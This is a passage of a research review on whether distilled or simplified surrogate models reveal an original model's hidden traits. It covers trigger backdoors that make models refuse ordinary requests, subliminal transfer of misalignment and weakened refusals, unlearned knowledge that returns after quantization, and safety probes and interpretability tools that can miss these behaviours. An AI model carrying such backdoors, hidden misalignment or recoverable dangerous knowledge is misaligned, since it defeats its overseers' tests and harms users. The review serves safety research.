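For house numbers, random targets produced as much agreement as the real teacher. On TinyImageNet, the teacher made almost no difference until the researchers altered its training images, which lowered its accuracy on them from 99.98% to 84%. The loss explains why. At T = 1, the push on the student's logit for a wrong answer k depends on

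qₖ − αpₖ

so the teacher draws the student toward a wrong answer in proportion to the probability pₖ that it gives that answer. A teacher that has fitted its training data almost perfectly gives wrong answers almost no probability there. Its outputs are nearly the same as the correct labels, and the student learns little about what makes this teacher different from any other.

When distillation did increase agreement, the increase was mainly on the teacher's mistakes. In the largest case, the identical networks trained on Shakespeare, agreement rose by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong and by just over 2 where it was right. Some of this imbalance is expected, since separately trained networks already agree on many correct answers, so agreement has less room to rise there.

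Mason-Williams and colleagues see a danger in students copying mistakes, because a developer who deploys the student may inherit the teacher's faults, but for a safety test this copying is an advantage. They also trained a teacher on text in which every "the" had become "tha". When prompted with "th", this teacher wrote "tha" 454 times and "the" 285 times. Networks trained without the teacher averaged 106 "tha" and 665 "the". Students averaged 436 and 344 with α = 0.9, but 106 and 676 with α = 0.1, so a student that also learns from correct answers can lose the fault almost completely. This fault appears constantly in ordinary text, but one that depends on a rare trigger might never appear in the distillation set, which is why other experiments plant hidden traits and check whether students acquire them.

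### Better answers without the same reasoning

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compares three distillation methods on language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 19 tests of reasoning and instruction following. Distillation improved the smallest models' average scores by up to about 10%, but improved the 7-billion-parameter models' average scores by only about 1.3%.

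On two of six mathematics tests, students that performed better agreed with their teachers less often, and on the other four there was no clear relationship. The team also used BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share, to compare the students' written solutions with their teachers'. By this measure, distilled students resembled their teachers more than ordinary fine-tuned models did, but the resemblance did not predict performance on any mathematics test.

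BLEU compares wording, so two solutions that use the same steps in different words can score low. Ramesh and colleagues got almost the same ranking with a measure of similarity in meaning. Neither measure checks the logic of each step, so a high score is poor evidence that a student works like its teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more generally that matching answers is weaker evidence of fidelity than matching probabilities, and that students inherit only some of a teacher's properties.

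### Changing the factors behind an image

Interventions on the input can show which information a student uses. Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, define a mechanism in these terms. Let z be the list of factors that produce an input x(z), and let I be some of those factors. A model f uses mechanism I on that input if

f(x(z′)) = f(x(z)) for every z′ that has the same values as z for the factors in I

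The condition is that no factor outside I affects the answer. The set of all factors always meets this condition, so the smallest set that meets it is the informative one. A student is a good stand-in for its teacher if the two have the same mechanisms, which is a form of interventional agreement.

The team built images with three cues to the correct label. Each image joined a photograph of an object to a picture of clothing with the same class number, so airplanes went with T-shirts. A box of random pixels covered part of the photograph, and its position could also indicate the label. Every dataset contained at least one of the three cues, giving seven possible datasets and 49 ways to pair a teacher's training set with a student's. The researchers tested each student on all seven kinds of image, for 343 results per loss function, and repeated every run with three random seeds. Teachers and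 students had the same architecture.

With the ordinary distillation loss, students tended to learn the simplest cue. When the box was informative in both datasets, the student learned to use it with almost 100% accuracy and largely ignored the photograph. The teacher had the same bias, so in this case the student inherited its shortcut.

Students could also learn a cue the teacher never used. Suppose the teacher relies on the box, and the box and the clothing always indicate the same label in the distillation set. A student that uses only the clothing will match all the teacher's answers on that set. If someone then moves only the box, the teacher's answer changes but the student's does not. Wu and colleagues found that students learned the clothing cue when it accompanied the box in the distillation set.

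A second experiment used strings of ones and zeros. The teacher had learned a hard rule. Some bits indicate which part of the string to examine, and the answer is whether that part contains an odd or even number of ones. In some of the distillation strings, a few extra bits provided an easier cue to the same answer. Students never learned the hard rule if every string contained the cue. Otherwise they did learn it, but took longer as strings without the cue became rarer. A student that relies entirely on the cue can match the teacher on the whole distillation set, but it will match only about half of the teacher's answers when the cue is random.

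### Matching slopes and internal features

Wu and colleagues tried two additions to the loss. The first penalizes differences between the Jacobians of the student and the teacher:

‖Jₛ(x) − Jₜ(x)‖²

Suppose an input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in the distillation set. The teacher outputs x₁ and the student outputs x₂. Their outputs match on the whole set, but their Jacobians are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the penalty is 2. Matching Jacobians is roughly like matching outputs on many slightly altered copies of each input, including copies in which x₁ and x₂ differ.

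In the image experiments, the penalty made students less likely to learn cues found only in their own data and more likely to keep those found only in the teacher's. In the string experiment, it helped students learn the hard rule faster, but only if some strings lacked the easy cue. The effect on images was small, though, and the KL divergence from the teacher fell when the student's and teacher's datasets were the same but rose when they differed. Slopes describe how a model responds to small changes, so they may not indicate how it responds to a large one, such as a new object or an added phrase. Other researchers use the same penalty when replacing layers inside a network.

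The second addition, contrastive distillation, matches internal features from the layer just before the output. A small helper network takes one set of features from the teacher and one from the student and estimates whether both come from the same image. The student learns to produce features that make this easy. If the teacher doesn't use the box, its features contain little information about the box, which probably makes the student rely less on the box too.

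Of the three methods, this one gave the lowest KL divergence from the teacher. It also strongly suppressed the box cue when only one of the two datasets contained it. But it trained slowly, and accuracy was around 40% lower after the fixed training time. A low KL divergence can partly reflect low confidence. If the teacher assigns 99% probability to one of ten answers, a student that assigns 10% to every answer has a KL divergence of about 2.2, while a confidently wrong student that assigns 0.1% to the teacher's answer has a divergence of about 6.8. The largest divergences under this method occurred on images whose cues were absent from both datasets, the kind of shift a safety tester may worry about most.

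Mason-Williams and colleagues tried a simpler form of feature matching in small language models. Disagreement with the teacher fell from 25.2% in the controls to 24.1% when they matched the fourth block of layers and to 20.4% when they matched the fifth. Again, the closer students mainly copied more of the teacher's mistakes.

### What the interventions predict about shift

These experiments show that two models can agree on the distillation set and still respond differently when a cue changes. Unless the set contains examples in which the cues predict different labels, the student can match the teacher without using the same cue. This is consistent with the bound on disagreement under a shift, which gives no guarantee for inputs that never occur in the original data.

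The experiments do not show that interventional agreement predicts behavior under a different shift. The altered images were the unfamiliar inputs, so the two standards coincide here. Two models that respond alike to a moved box might still respond differently to a change that nobody tested. Wu and colleagues also caution that their results depend on the dataset and should not be considered general.

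*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) reports a related weakness in larger language models. Students fall much further behind their teachers on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. The paper's remedy is to give more weight to examples on which the teacher's predictions do not depend on incidental cues. This should make the student more robust but possibly a worse surrogate, because the teacher would still use shortcuts that the student has learned to avoid.

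### Do internal probes carry over?

A student can match its teacher's outputs but compute them differently. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the language model GPT-2 small with its distilled version, DistilGPT2, on continuing number sequences. Disabling the attention head that detects numbers reduced the teacher's preference for the correct answer by 33%, but the student's by 88%. The student also lacked a head that detects repeated items. Haskins and Adams expect such a student to be less robust under distribution shift, but this experiment did not test that.

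A tool built to read one model's internals may still work on a successor. One such tool is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations and flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to distinguish harmful requests from safe ones, then ran them unchanged on versions of those models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1. Each student started with its base model's weights, and R1 was the teacher, so the experiment tests whether the base model's internals survive distillation, not whether the student acquires R1's.

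The training prompts came from XSTest, in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. The test prompts came from OR-Bench. AUC measures how well a probe's scores separate safe from unsafe prompts. It is the share of all safe-unsafe pairs in which the unsafe prompt gets the higher score, so 0.5 is chance.

| Base model | AUC on XSTest | Change after distillation, XSTest | Change after distillation, OR-Bench |
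|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | −0.015 |

The probes worked about as well as before, even though distillation had rotated the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts. A probe responds only to movement along its own direction, so part of the rotation may not affect it. The size of the internal change was a poor predictor of whether the probe still worked, much as weight distance is of changes in behavior.

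The probes are less reliable as a filter with a fixed threshold. The same probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Tsatsos did not measure whether any of the models refused the requests. A distilled model could represent a request as harmful, just as its base model does, and still comply with it.

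## Experiments with a known hidden ability or trait

A surrogate that shows nothing dangerous is hard to interpret when nobody knows everything the original model can do. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the original an ability or trait and checking whether the surrogate has it too.

Some hidden behaviors, such as refusing in response to a trigger, appear as soon as the model receives the right input, so testers can measure the detection rate directly. Other abilities may not appear on any input until someone trains the model further. To find such an ability, testers train both models a little on the relevant material and compare how fast they improve. A model that still has the ability in its weights usually needs much less training than one that never had it.

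### Two students with the same outputs

Machine unlearning means removing knowledge or an ability from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Ideally, the resulting model behaves exactly like one that never had the ability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether matching that behavior is enough to remove the ability.

In their language experiment, the unwanted ability was Korean. They trained a network with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), half of them English and half Korean. They trained a second network with the same architecture, the clean model, on only the English half. In the arithmetic experiment, the unwanted ability was multiplication and division. The first network learned all four operations from equations and word problems mixed with English text. For the clean model, the researchers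 replaced the multiplication and division problems with more English text.

In each experiment, they then trained two students to match the clean model's output probabilities on both the wanted and the unwanted material. One student started from the weights of the network that had the unwanted ability, and the other started from random weights. Both students' KL divergence from the clean model approached zero. On Korean text, each student made almost the same predictions as a network that had never learned Korean.

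Finally, the researchers trained both students and the clean model on the unwanted material for 500 steps, using several learning rates. The student that started from the old weights quickly regained the ability. The one that started from random weights learned at nearly the same pace as the clean model. This difference appeared at every learning rate.

If the first student is the original and the second is its surrogate, the surrogate doesn't show how easily someone could restore the hidden ability in the original, even though the two agree almost perfectly, including on inputs that call for that ability. A larger sample would eventually expose a difference that depended on a rare trigger, but more Korean text would not help here, because the two models also agree on Korean text. A record of which weights each student started from would have distinguished the two students.

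### Replacing the old weights by degrees

Developers who want to remove an ability rarely have a clean model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues also tried three ordinary unlearning methods. One increases the loss on unwanted material while reducing it on the rest, another trains the model to spread its guesses evenly on unwanted material, and the third pushes its internal activations in a random direction. The resulting models suppressed the ability but relearned it quickly. When the researchers distilled these models into students with random starting weights, the students kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data.

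The quality of the teacher affected how well the student resisted relearning. In arithmetic, the third method's teacher scored only 62% on addition and subtraction and still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems. The second method's teacher scored 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division, and its student resisted relearning better.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried replacing only part of the old weights:

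θ_start = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

Here θ_suppressed is the weights after unlearning, N is a set of random weights, and β scales N. Setting α to 0 changes nothing, while setting both α and β to 1 gives a new random network. The main runs used β = 0.1, so if the random weights are about as large overall as the old ones, the relative weight distance at the start of distillation is almost exactly α. The researchers distilled the suppressed model's outputs into this damaged copy until it regained 95% of the wanted performance or had gone through the pretraining data once.

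Higher values of α made relearning slower but required more computation. In the language experiment, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while in arithmetic the benefit was meaningful only from about 0.55. At its strongest setting, the method used 60% to 80% of the computation needed to train a model on filtered data and matched that model's resistance to relearning. Weight distance was therefore informative within this procedure, since copies that started further from the old weights kept less of the ability. But copies with a higher α also went through more distillation, so distance may not be the only cause.

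Lee and colleagues also applied the method to Gemma 2 2B, an existing language model, to remove knowledge that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. With α = 0.25 and no added noise, the model relearned more slowly in both areas. But its general knowledge scores fell by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they distilled on too little data, only 0.015% the size of the original training set.

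### Removed knowledge that returns after rounding

Removed knowledge can also return without further training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, fine-tuned models on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and then applied unlearning. With unlearning methods designed to preserve other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before 4-bit quantization and 83% after it.

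The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Gradient ascent trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely. Negative preference optimization treats that text as examples of bad answers.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | | 13.6 |
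| Unlearned: gradient ascent, KL penalty on other text | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Unlearned: negative preference optimization, training on other text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Unlearned: gradient ascent, training on other text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |

At full precision, the model in the third row reproduced the novels no better than a model fine-tuned without them. After quantization to 4 bits, it scored 89% as high as the 4-bit model that had not unlearned anything. Quantization did not raise the score of the model fine-tuned without the novels, so the recovered text must have come from knowledge left in the weights.

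Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to rounding. To protect other abilities, unlearning methods usually change the weights very little. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.237 to 0.241. If 4-bit values are 0.1 apart, both weights round to 0.2, and the change disappears. 8-bit steps are 16 times finer, so the weights round to 0.2375 and 0.24375, and the change survives. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation. A change of 0.004 can still push a weight across a 4-bit rounding boundary, but if weights are spread evenly between boundaries 0.1 apart, this happens only 4% of the time.

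The 4-bit copy of the unlearned model is therefore nearly the same as the 4-bit copy of the model before unlearning. It would give false alarms as a surrogate for the full-precision model's current behavior, because it recites passages that the full-precision model no longer does. It is more useful as a warning about what the weights still contain. The 8-bit copy matches current behavior much better but gives no such warning.

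Larger weight changes can prevent the recovery, but they can also damage the model in other ways. When Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate on the most relevant parts of the network, the third row's 4-bit score fell from 75.6 to 16.4. With another method, the same approach cut a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2. Newer methods, including *KUDA* (2026) and the one in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), largely keep the knowledge from returning at 4 bits.

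An unlearned model may still hold the knowledge even if quantization doesn't bring it back. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned an unlearned model on general instructions to repair its ability to answer questions. This also restored its knowledge of the news articles it had unlearned, although the instructions were unlikely to contain them.

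### Traits carried by number sequences

Distillation can also pass on a trait that appears nowhere in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026).

Researchers told the language model GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and basic punctuation, then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining answers. This student never saw the instruction about owls. It named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterward. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no comparable effect. Showing a model the same sequences in its prompt instead of training on them didn't work either,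 so the model could not simply read the trait in the data.

The same method transmitted misalignment. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and had it generate numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. When the student was trained instead on solutions to school mathematics problems, filtered for correct answers and harmless content, the rate was about 8%. Ordinary questions revealed this hidden behavior without further training.

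Most transfers between different models failed. For example, numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably affect Qwen2.5-7B. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which transmitted preferences to each other and reportedly started from the same weights.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this pattern. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one training step that reduces some loss, such as a measure of how rarely it favors owls. The student then takes one step toward matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. If both steps are small enough, the student's step also reduces the same loss for the student, unless the two steps are exactly perpendicular.

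The reason is easiest to see when the student minimizes the squared difference in outputs. Let d be the teacher's change in weights, and let A(x) be the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight. On input x, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about A(x)d. The student's step is then a positive multiple of

E[A(x)ᵀA(x)] d

To see whether this step goes in the same direction as d, take the inner product of the two:

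dᵀ E[A(x)ᵀA(x)] d = E[‖A(x)d‖²]

This cannot be negative, whether the inputs are numbers, random noise or text about owls. To this approximation, it is zero only if the teacher's step doesn't change the teacher's outputs on those inputs. If the two models start from different weights, the student's first step mainly reduces the difference between the starting models, and the teacher's new trait barely affects that step.

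The theorem guarantees the direction of the effect but not that the effect will be large. It also covers only a single small step on complete outputs, while the experiments used many steps on filtered samples of text.

A small image experiment comes closer to these conditions. Cloud and colleagues gave a network ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and some extra outputs with no meaning. They trained one copy, the teacher, to recognize handwritten digits using only the digit outputs. Another copy, the student, started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. Its training included no digit images or labels, yet it recognized digits with high accuracy. With enough extra outputs, its accuracy came close to the teacher's. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyzes this result by tracing how an update on a noise image changes the student's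 prediction for a digit image.

When Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) first announced *Subliminal Learning*, they wrote that the effect requires the teacher and student to share a base model. The *Nature* version adds that matched behavior can partly replace shared weights. The researchers gave a digit-classifying student different random starting weights from the teacher's and first trained it to imitate the extra outputs of the teacher's untrained network. Then they distilled the trained teacher's extra outputs into the student as before. More of this preliminary training raised the student's accuracy, up to about 37% with three extra outputs, compared with 10% for guessing. Some of the effect remained even when the student had a different architecture.

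### Related students and fresh ones

The students in the two lines of research had different histories, which may explain why distillation removed an ability in one and carried a trait in the other. Lee and colleagues' fresh student imitated only models that no longer showed the unwanted ability. In the digit experiment, the student with different weights imitated the teacher from before its training and then the trained teacher, so it could follow the change. Cloud and colleagues warn that distillation may fail to remove unwanted properties when teacher and student have similar base models.

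A surrogate that shares the original's ancestry can therefore keep a hidden ability or trait that a fresh student may lack, even when both produce the same outputs. Someone who wants to know what a model could do after further training should test a copy of its weights, because a fresh student may give false reassurance. A developer who wants the ability gone would rather deploy the fresh student.

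### What the student picks up

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace most of the effect in language models to a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behavior when added to its internal activations. They calculated how an instruction, such as one to love cats, changed the teacher's activations on average. The student acquired almost none of the preference when they removed this shift while the teacher was writing numbers, but it did acquire the preference when they added the shift without giving the instruction. Training also moved the student's activations in a similar direction, and undoing that movement removed more than half of the trait.

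This explains why some traits transfer and others do not. Across 16 animals, how well a vector worked when added directly to Qwen2.5-7B correlated at 0.75 with how strongly the student acquired the preference. Preferences for four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer at all. The peacock's vector worked, but the student acquired the preference only after ten passes through the data instead of two. A student that lacks its teacher's trait may therefore have had too little training.

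*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes a different account. It treats the teacher as essentially a random network that turns a trait into arbitrary patterns in the data. Only a student with nearly the same internal structure can connect those patterns with the trait. This fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that shuffling the numbers greatly weakens the effect. Under both accounts, transfer between unrelated models should be poor.

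A student that starts as an exact copy of the original's base model can still fail to acquire the original's trait. Blank and colleagues found that the trait transferred with low-rank training, but not with full fine-tuning in any of the three models they tried. Transfer also required an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, although they mention other work in which a simpler optimizer was sufficient.

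### How much of a weakness passes on

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured the size of the effect for a trait that matters to safety. They weakened the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by altering their internal activations, then recorded their answers to harmless prompts. Students that started from the same models learned from these answers. The transfer ratio is

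(student's compliance − control student's compliance) / (weakened teacher's compliance − normal teacher's compliance)

where compliance is the share of 100 harmful requests that a model answers. The control student learned from the normal teacher. The table gives the results for the three strongest settings.

| Teacher | Teacher's compliance | Student's compliance | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
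| Llama-2, moderately weakened | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama-2, strongly weakened | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama-2, most weakened | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5, moderately weakened | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5, strongly weakened | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5, most weakened | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

These figures limit how well a student could serve as a surrogate. The moderately weakened Llama-2 teacher complied with 45 requests and its student with only 5, so testing the student would detect at most 11% of the requests the teacher answers. For the most weakened Qwen2.5 teacher, the limit is 65%, so testing its student would still miss at least a third of those requests, even though the student's safety was clearly affected.

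The evidence comes from 100 requests and a single AI judge. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's outputs were garbled. König and colleagues did not test whether altering the activations in a random direction would have a similar effect. Unlike number sequences, ordinary answers may contain visible signs of a less cautious teacher, so some of the transfer may not be subliminal.

### Triggers missing from the student's data

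A preference for owls or a general loss of refusals can affect a teacher's outputs on many prompts, but a behavior that depends on a trigger may leave ordinary outputs almost unchanged, as in the one-in-a-million example.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to refuse ordinary requests whenever a trigger was present. The teachers did so at least 98.5% of the time. The researchers then distilled the teachers into student models using number sequences or ordinary questions, without any examples of the triggered behavior. Students that learned from the teachers' written answers refused 1.72% of triggered prompts on average, slightly less than the 2.19% for models that had not been distilled.

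Students trained to match the teachers' output probabilities refused 20.47% of triggered prompts on average. These probabilities can reveal a slight tendency toward words the teacher did not choose, which its written answers do not show. The table shows the results for ordinary questions and the trigger that transferred best.

| Student | Trained on written answers | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
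| Gemma, same size as teacher | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, smaller | 0.0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen, same size as teacher | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen, smaller | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Since the teachers refused almost every triggered prompt, these percentages are close to detection rates. The best student also had few false alarms, refusing only 4% of prompts without the trigger. With other triggers, students trained on probabilities from ordinary questions refused as little as 6.5% of the time. Most of the results come from a single training run.

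The results were different for broader knowledge. Mansurov and colleagues trained other teachers on science test questions, and those teachers' students improved even when they learned only from number sequences. The average gain on one difficult test was 3.17 percentage points, but this gain is uncertain. In a control with the smaller Qwen student, a teacher without the special training produced more than half of the improvement, and the remaining difference was three questions. The same comparison on an easier test gave a much clearer gap of 8.87 points.

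*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller students in three model families. Selectivity was measured as the refusal rate with the exact trigger minus the average refusal rate with similar strings that should have no effect. When the distillation data contained no triggered prompts, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family. These students had learned partly from output probabilities, so the result appears to contradict the high rates above.

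Some of the difference may come from how the studies counted refusals. Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the teacher's exact refusal sentence. Mansurov and colleagues found that their students, including one that refused 85.5% of the time, worded their refusals differently and never repeated the teacher's sentence. The training methods and triggers also differed, so the two studies do not establish how often students inherit such behavior.

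Sumit and colleagues also trained students on data that did contain triggered prompts. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of a request also responded to it in the middle 44% to 89% of the time. Their students refused 85% to 88% of the time when the trigger was at the end, as in their own training data, but only 10% to 14% of the time when it was in the middle. Gemma students trained on the same prompts without a teacher had the same limitation. A student that shows the original's dangerous behavior may therefore have learned it from the training data, and may not show it in every situation where the original would.

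## Experiments that simplify a network's internals

A network with simplified internals can help predict what the original will do on unfamiliar inputs only if the two still behave alike there.

### Simplified attention in bracket languages

Friedman and colleagues tested this with small Transformers trained on 200,000 strings of brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, each closing bracket matched the most recent one still open, and the nesting never went deeper than 10 levels. The researchers scored the networks on closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their opening brackets, using several kinds of test string:

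- On familiar structures, where the order of openings and closings had appeared in training but with other types of bracket, the networks were always right.
- On new structures with no deeper nesting, they were almost always right.
- On strings with deeper nesting, they were right about 75% of the time.

An attention layer computes a query for the current position and a key for each position it can draw on. Both are lists of numbers. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its position receives. In the trained networks, the first layer apparently computed how deeply nested each bracket was, and the second used this depth to find the most recent bracket still open.

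Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's keys and queries. In one version, they used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the keys and queries of 1,000 training strings varied most, and kept only the first few. In another, they sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each key and query with the center of the nearest cluster.

With only four dimensions, the simplified network matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of familiar structures. On new structures, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Clustering produced the same kind of gap. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network did poorly at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, where the original still succeeded.

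The simplified keys and queries seem to keep coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions. Suppose one direction separates odd from even depths with values of −10 and 10, and another separates depths of the same parity with values of −1 and 1. Dropping the second direction keeps 99% of the variance. This does no harm when the nearby open brackets differ in parity, but the network can no longer distinguish depth 9 from depth 11. Friedman and colleagues suggest that choosing the directions from unfamiliar strings as well might help in some cases, but a feature can matter a great deal even if it varies little.

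These surrogates can do less with unfamiliar inputs than the original can. If a harmful behavior depended on such an ability, the surrogate might not show it.

### A surrogate that does better than its original

Friedman and colleagues also tried one-hot attention, which gives all attention to the highest-scoring position. Unlike the other simplifications, it doesn't depend on a sample of data. The one-hot network closely matched the original on familiar and new structures, but not on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original.

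The improvement was clearest where the original model gave the correct bracket the highest score but also attended to others. Suppose the correct bracket receives 40% of the attention and several wrong ones share the remaining 60%. Together, the wrong brackets can outweigh the correct one and cause a mistake. One-hot attention prevents this by putting all the attention on the highest-scoring bracket, which here is the correct one.

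If that mistake were the dangerous behavior, the one-hot network would not reveal it. We could not have predicted this from the network's close match on new structures, so agreement under one shift does not guarantee agreement under another.

### Predicting computer code

The same researchers trained larger networks, with four layers of four attention heads each, to predict the next character in Java functions with at most three levels of nested brackets. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, considering only characters that the original network predicted correctly.

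The simplified networks matched their originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. Deeper nesting in Java functions made no clear difference to how often the networks matched. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text also helps predict which bracket comes next.

The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function than for spaces and Java keywords. In the most extreme case, reducing a single head to 16 of its 64 dimensions lowered agreement on the characters in repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The original network had predicted all of these characters correctly, so every disagreement was an error by the simplified network. The head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current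 text and helps copy what came next.

These networks were still small, and each test simplified only one part. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole circuit, a group of parts that work together, could produce larger differences.

### Replacement models built from transcoders

Besides attention, each layer of a Transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary neurons that processes each position separately. These neurons are hard to read because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP. It has many more nodes, called features, but uses only a few of them at a time. For an input x, it computes

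a = JumpReLU(Ex), ŷ = Da

where E and D are weight matrices, a lists how active each feature is, and ŷ is the predicted output of the MLP. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the prediction error while penalizing active features, and many of the resulting features respond to a recognizable concept.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the output of their own layer and of every later one:

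ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), with k running from 1 to ℓ

In one experiment, a cross-layer transcoder replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model, while the attention layers stayed in place. The transcoder had 10 million features, about 88 of which were active per token. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases.

That figure comes from a difficult sample. Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. That paper used a different model and its own prompts, so the difference between the two figures does not measure progress.

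To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added the transcoder's errors back in and held the attention patterns fixed. These corrections guarantee that the model reproduces the original's output exactly, so the match is not evidence of fidelity. To test fidelity, they changed features in the corrected model, made the corresponding changes in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and they diverged further in later layers.

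Results can also depend on which transcoder researchers choose. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) applied the same steering test to several cross-layer transcoders. The size of the effect varied by a factor of more than a million, and the variation depended on the transcoder rather than the language model.

Unusual prompts are a particular problem because a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to reproduce them badly. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. When they tried to trace the refusal, almost everything they found at the scrambled words was transcoder error, which no feature explained. Safety testers often want to understand prompts like this one.

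### A memorized input

Even a transcoder with very small errors may work differently from the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a function that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = max(0, xᵢ) + max(0, −xᵢ)

In the training data, each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned almost exactly the right features, one for each number's positive values and one for its negative values.

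Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up, for example, 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature,

p · max(0, λ(p·x) − b)

where p·x is the sum of the first three numbers, and λ and b are constants set by training. This feature recognizes p and outputs p. The original contains nothing like it and treats p as it treats any other input.

The transcoder memorizes p because active features are penalized, and memorizing this input needs only one active feature, while the correct method needs three. In Olah's experiments, the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty determined whether a memorizing feature appeared.

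The difference shows up when the input changes slightly. Suppose λ is 1, b is 2, and the memorizing feature is the only one active near p. Both models return 1, 1, 1 for the first three numbers of p. If the first number falls to 0.9, the original returns 0.9, 1, 1, but the transcoder returns 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. Their Jacobians at p, restricted to these three numbers, are

| Model | Jacobian |
|---|---|
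| Original | [1, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1] |
| Transcoder | [1, 1, 1; 1, 1, 1; 1, 1, 1] |

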